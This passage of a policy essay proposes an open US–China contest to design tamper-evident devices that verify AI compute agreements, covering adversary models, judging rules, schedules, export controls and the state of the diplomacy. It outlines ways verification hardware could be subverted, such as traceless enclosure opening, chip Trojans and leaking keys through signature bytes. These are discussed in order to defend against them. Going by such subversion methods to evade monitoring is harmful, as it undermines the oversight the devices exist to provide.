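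| Chip Trojan contest | Yes | Yes | Moderate: scoring software | Files only, no chips | Not sought |
| AVNG | Joint team, no contest | No | Strong: the parties had to agree | No | No treaty to use it |
| UK–Norway barrier | Joint team of allies | No | Strong: both had to agree | Yes | No treaty to use it |

No case meets all five conditions, and the ten cases differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. But the two cases in which outsiders could refuse a cipher make a useful comparison. ZUC's designers repaired their cipher when foreigners found faults, and 3GPP accepted it. The NSA would not fully explain Simon and Speck, and ISO rejected them.

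Holding a contest guarantees little by itself, and its rules matter more. Bernstein points out that DES came out of the first cryptographic competition, but its key was short enough for attackers to exploit.

### What the call would ask for

No government or research group has proposed the contest described here. It combines features of the ten cases, and its figures are illustrative.

The call for submissions would start with one narrow task. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a scheme that combines narrow-purpose devices in data centres with a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that can run computations without exposing private data. The contest would cover only the devices, whose task might be to take a random sample of the traffic between servers, sign a hash of it and release nothing else.

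Entrants would have to defend against two adversaries:

- A cheating Prover has the full design, keeps the devices in its own building for five years and can practise on spare copies. It succeeds if a device signs a false record, or if it can open a device without leaving traces.
- A hostile Verifier may have made some of the devices, and may send them any message the rules allow. It succeeds if a device releases anything beyond the agreed output, or if it can stop or slow the AI chips.

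NIST measured the strength of its post-quantum candidates in computing operations, but money and equipment are better measures for an attack on hardware. Suppose that hiding a forbidden training run meant altering 1,000 devices at $50,000 each. A state might well pay that $50 million, since 10,000 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million. The call for submissions would therefore have to require that an enclosure show traces if someone forces it open, and specify how reliably inspectors must notice them.

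A contest could also set requirements for speed, power use and price. The judges would discard designs that failed any of them and choose among the rest on security alone. Bernstein compares choosing a cipher to choosing a messenger. A commander who knows when the message must arrive has less need of the fastest runner. Under that rule, Serpent might have beaten Rijndael, depending on the speed NIST had required on smart cards.

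Pass marks can also be wrong, as Bernstein thinks NIST's preimage requirement for hash functions was. The two states could allow one revision of the pass marks after the first round and apply it to every entry.

### Three tracks

Few teams are expert in cryptographic protocols, low-level software and chip design at once, so the contest would have a track for each.

| Track | What entrants submit | What an attacker has to demonstrate |
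|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Exact rules for what the device records, signs and releases | A false record that passes, or a secret hidden in a permitted message |
| Firmware | Short source code that follows the protocol | An input that makes the code break the rules |
| Chip | Source code, layout and enclosure | A key taken from a test chip, an opening that leaves no trace, or a Trojan that inspectors miss |

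A small university group could then enter the protocol track without access to a factory. But firmware and chip teams would need a protocol to work from before the winning one was chosen. The sponsors could supply a provisional protocol for the early rounds and replace it with the winner in the final round, when attackers would test the complete device. Combining the parts earlier would be better, because a sound protocol can fail on a particular chip, as the timing attacks on AES showed.

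The organisers could also measure how well the reviewers detect sabotage, which the Underhanded C Contest did not do. They would commission some sabotaged programs and layouts and mix them in with the honest entries. If reviewers found only six out of ten of the sabotaged entries, both states would know how far to trust a clean review.

The enclosure may not suit a pure contest, because it is the part Aarne and Petrie most want the two sides to design together. Engineers from both sides could take the best enclosure from the second round and rework it together, with each side justifying its changes to the other.

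### Rounds and schedule

AES took about four years from the call to the final standard, and the first post-quantum standards took almost eight. A hardware contest would also need time to produce chips. If a factory needs nine months to make, package and test a small batch, and the contest needs two batches, that adds 18 months, for an estimated total of five and a half to nine and a half years.

One schedule near the fast end would look like this:

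| Stage | Months | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Entry period | 12 | Teams prepare designs for one or more tracks |
| Round 1 | 12 | Anyone attacks the specifications, code and layouts |
| Round 2 | 18 | A factory makes test chips of about six designs, then laboratories attack them for nine months |
| Round 3 | 18 | The factory makes repaired versions, and laboratories attack complete devices |
| Decision | 9 | The judges publish their choice and answer comments |

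That adds up to 69 months, or five years and nine months, not counting the time to negotiate the call and produce devices for actual data centres. A serious flaw found in round 3 would add another 18 months. The schedule is optimistic, since OpenTitan took about seven years to reach commercial laptops even though it had no rival entries to compare.

The unpaid researchers who attacked NIST's candidates needed little more than computers and time, but attacking chips takes lasers, microscopes and many spare copies of each chip. The sponsors would have to supply the chips and pay for laboratory time from a fund to which both states contributed equally. Otherwise each state would be tempted to pay only for attacks on the other side's entries.

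### Judges from both sides

Each state would appoint five judges, and those ten would choose five more from other countries. A design would need at least eight of the 15 votes, including at least three from each state's judges, so neither state could be outvoted. If only three judges from each state supported a design, it would also need the votes of two judges from other countries.

The panel would disclose any contact with intelligence agencies and publish its members' names, which ICCS had not done in its March 2026 slides. It would answer every technical objection in writing. A judge who voted against a design would have to name the requirement it failed, so that the designers could fix the design. If somebody challenged one of the panel's own calculations, as Bernstein challenged NIST's figures for Kyber-512, other reviewers would decide who was right.

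These rules could not prevent a government from ordering its five judges to refuse everything. They would make the refusal easier to recognise.

### Each side makes its own copies

The usual way to check AES software is to compare outputs. This could also work for a verification device if each side made its own copies of the winning design. Optical splitters would send the same traffic to one copy made by the Prover and one made by the Verifier. Both copies would use random numbers that the two sides had generated together, so their records should be identical.

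The Verifier could rely on the record because its own factory made one of the copies. The Prover would let a record leave the building only if it matched the record from its own copy, so the Verifier's copy would have very little room to add secrets. A device that only receives light through a splitter also cannot directly disrupt the AI chips.

A rigged signer could leak data through its signatures. The two copies have different private keys, so their signatures differ, and many schemes allow several valid signatures on the same record. In the smallest version of SLH-DSA, each signature includes a 16-byte value that a rigged signer could choose freely. At four signatures an hour, it could leak 1,536 bytes a day. Leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than a million years, but a 32-byte encryption key would fit in two signatures. Entrants in the protocol track would have to prevent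 such leaks.

The Verifier's copies would still be in the Prover's building, protected only by their enclosures. But production would be simpler to supervise than in Aarne and Petrie's plan, which would lock factory machines to one design unless an international official authorised another. This is because the two sides would use separate factories, and each would watch its own and take apart a random sample of the other's devices.

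### Who could run it?

No existing sponsor is obviously neutral. China would have little reason to trust a contest run by NIST, and the United States would have little reason to trust one run by ICCS. Even Singapore and India, which might seem better hosts, joined the United States and seven other partners in a November 2026 declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Asked about the declaration, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

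ISO already has members from both countries and decides by consensus, but it mostly judges designs that others submit. An academic committee like the one behind CAESAR could run the rounds well, but it has no power to get chips made or to commit a government to anything.

Joint sponsorship is probably the most workable choice, with the two governments approving the call and an academic committee doing the daily work. The IAEA's part in planning the AVNG is a precedent for adding an international body. Neither state has to believe that anyone is neutral, since each has its own judges, its own copies and a veto. The drawback is that either state can stop the contest at any time.

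### A flaw that one state keeps to itself

A state could take part, find a weakness in the leading design and say nothing. Suppose that the design has one serious flaw. If one state's analysts find it with probability 0.3, and public reviewers independently find it with probability 0.8, then the chance that the state alone knows about it is

0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06.

The six per cent chance applies to each flaw, so with ten such flaws, the chance that the state has at least one to itself is 1 − 0.94^10, or about 46%.

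The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Some flaws are much harder to find than others, and a state's analysts may have skills or AI models that the public lacks. Suppose that 80% of flaws are ordinary and 20% are obscure. Public reviewers find 95% of the ordinary ones and 20% of the obscure ones, which still averages 80%. The state finds 25% of the ordinary flaws and 50% of the obscure ones, which still averages 30%. The chance that it alone knows about a given flaw is now

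(0.8 × 0.25 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.09,

half as much again as before. The error can go the other way. If the state's analysts had much the same training as the public reviewers and found 36% of the ordinary flaws but only 6% of the obscure ones, the figure would be about 0.024. The two averages alone allow anything from 0 to 0.2.

A state that keeps quiet about a flaw takes a risk, because under a mutual agreement the same design would monitor its rival, who might have found the flaw too and be using it. That risk would deter a state that mainly wanted the agreement to work, but not one that intended to cheat anyway.

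Continuing to reward attacks after the contest would help more. If the public had a 30% chance each year of finding a flaw it had missed, the flaw would have a 17% chance of staying secret for five years. Once a flaw was found, the states would need a way to repair or replace devices quickly, and other evidence to rely on in the meantime. Baker and colleagues recommend several largely independent checks for this reason, including whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

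### AI would not wait

Six to nine years is a long time in AI. By the end of the contest, data centres might use different chips and connections, and the two states might care about different rules. AES has stayed useful because computers still need to encrypt blocks of data, but a tap built for one kind of cable may become obsolete if data centres switch to another.

The contest could therefore concentrate on the parts that change slowly, such as the signing chip, the enclosure and the method for jointly generating random numbers. The connection to the data centre's cables would be a separate, replaceable part. AI systems might also shorten the rounds by finding flaws sooner, but factories would still need time to make test chips.

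Waiting for a treaty before starting would be worse. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes from the nuclear agreements that AI researchers should develop secure and affordable verification methods in advance, and that states should build an initial, incomplete system whose gaps they can close quickly when the political will appears. Aarne and Petrie likewise expect any international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing" standard made from existing technology. A contest could run alongside that standard, and its winning designs could replace the interim devices piece by piece.

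Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis led rivals to cooperate relatively quickly. If an AI crisis did the same, governments would have to use whatever designs were ready. Even a half-finished contest would have given them published attacks and test results.

### Export controls

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and the two governments have so far kept these restrictions out of their talks on AI risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the US left chip controls out of its September 2026 proposal. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

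A contest could avoid much of this. US export rules generally exempt published technical information, and a small verification device does not need an advanced chip. Factories in both countries can make chips with older processes, and those chips are the easiest to inspect. Test equipment, commercial design software and private technical help might still need licences, so the sponsors would have to settle licensing before the call.

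Baker and colleagues suggest that if working devices let the United States verify how exported chips were used, it could replace sweeping bans with narrower conditions and let its companies sell more. That would give both the United States and China a commercial reason to take part. But China may not want the chips very much. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could get under licence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

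### Both sides have to say yes

AES spread because thousands of organisations each decided to use it, and none of them needed China's permission. But if either state refuses an agreement, there is no treaty in which to use a verification device, however good it is. This is the hardest objection to answer, because no contest rule can make a state want an agreement.

A device could still be useful before there is an international agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published a proposal for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country advances on its own track, on the premise that binding, enforceable US–China agreements are probably impossible for now. Each government could adopt the winning device for its own purposes, such as checking what its own AI companies report. A later agreement would then only have to add the exchange of records and the inspection of each other's devices.

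This would spread the design much as a cipher spreads, through separate decisions to adopt it. It would also reveal ordinary faults such as overheating and false alarms. But it would be a poor test of security, because a company trying to deceive its own government has far fewer resources than a state trying to deceive another.

### Two national designs used together

If the two states could not agree on a winner, they could each design a device to a common specification and install the two side by side. Aarne and Petrie proposed this for guarantee processors. They add that countries outside both blocs could also trust the pair if they did not expect the blocs to collude.

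A pair of devices protects the Verifier only as well as the Verifier's own device does, because the Prover could have rigged the other one when building it. If the Prover had a 6% chance of knowing a secret flaw in either device, its chance of defeating the pair should therefore be taken as 6%, not 0.36%. Each state would in effect rely on its own engineers. That removes most of the worry about a rival's trapdoor, but a national team working alone may make mistakes that rival entrants would have caught. Publishing both designs and paying people to attack them would recover some of that scrutiny.

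Disagreements between the devices would be a nuisance. Suppose that 1,000 pairs each process one record a second, and each device makes one error in a billion records. The pairs would then disagree about once every six days through no one's fault. The states would need a procedure for replaying the disputed record before anybody accused anyone of cheating. Two copies of one design would disagree less often, because the same programming error would usually produce the same wrong answer in both. (That is also why they would miss it.)

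Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc design the enclosures for the chips the other bloc uses, which would give each a strong incentive to make them hard to open. They would not do the same for the guarantee processor, because a hidden fault there might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

Two national designs are probably easier to negotiate than a single winner, but the devices can only be compared if both follow exactly the same protocol, and each side still has to inspect the other's hardware. The states could hold an open contest for the protocol and inspection methods, build their own chips, and swap enclosures.

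### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry described it as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

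As of early December, neither government had publicly put verification on the agenda. Bessent's list on 10 November consisted of testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in control, and the incident channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA reported that even the channel was not yet operating in mid-November.

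After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A network tap would be little help in checking this promise, because it cannot show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

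Outside experts do not expect much more soon. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

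Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November, Chinese and Western authors jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries could verify AI commitments. It discusses research on verification methods that both sides could trust, and calls for testing and for contact with public authorities and industry. A contest for the protocol alone would fit that description and would not need a treaty, a chip factory or an export licence for advanced chips.

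To negotiate the call for a contest, each government would still have to send both technical experts and political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that when the two governments met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.
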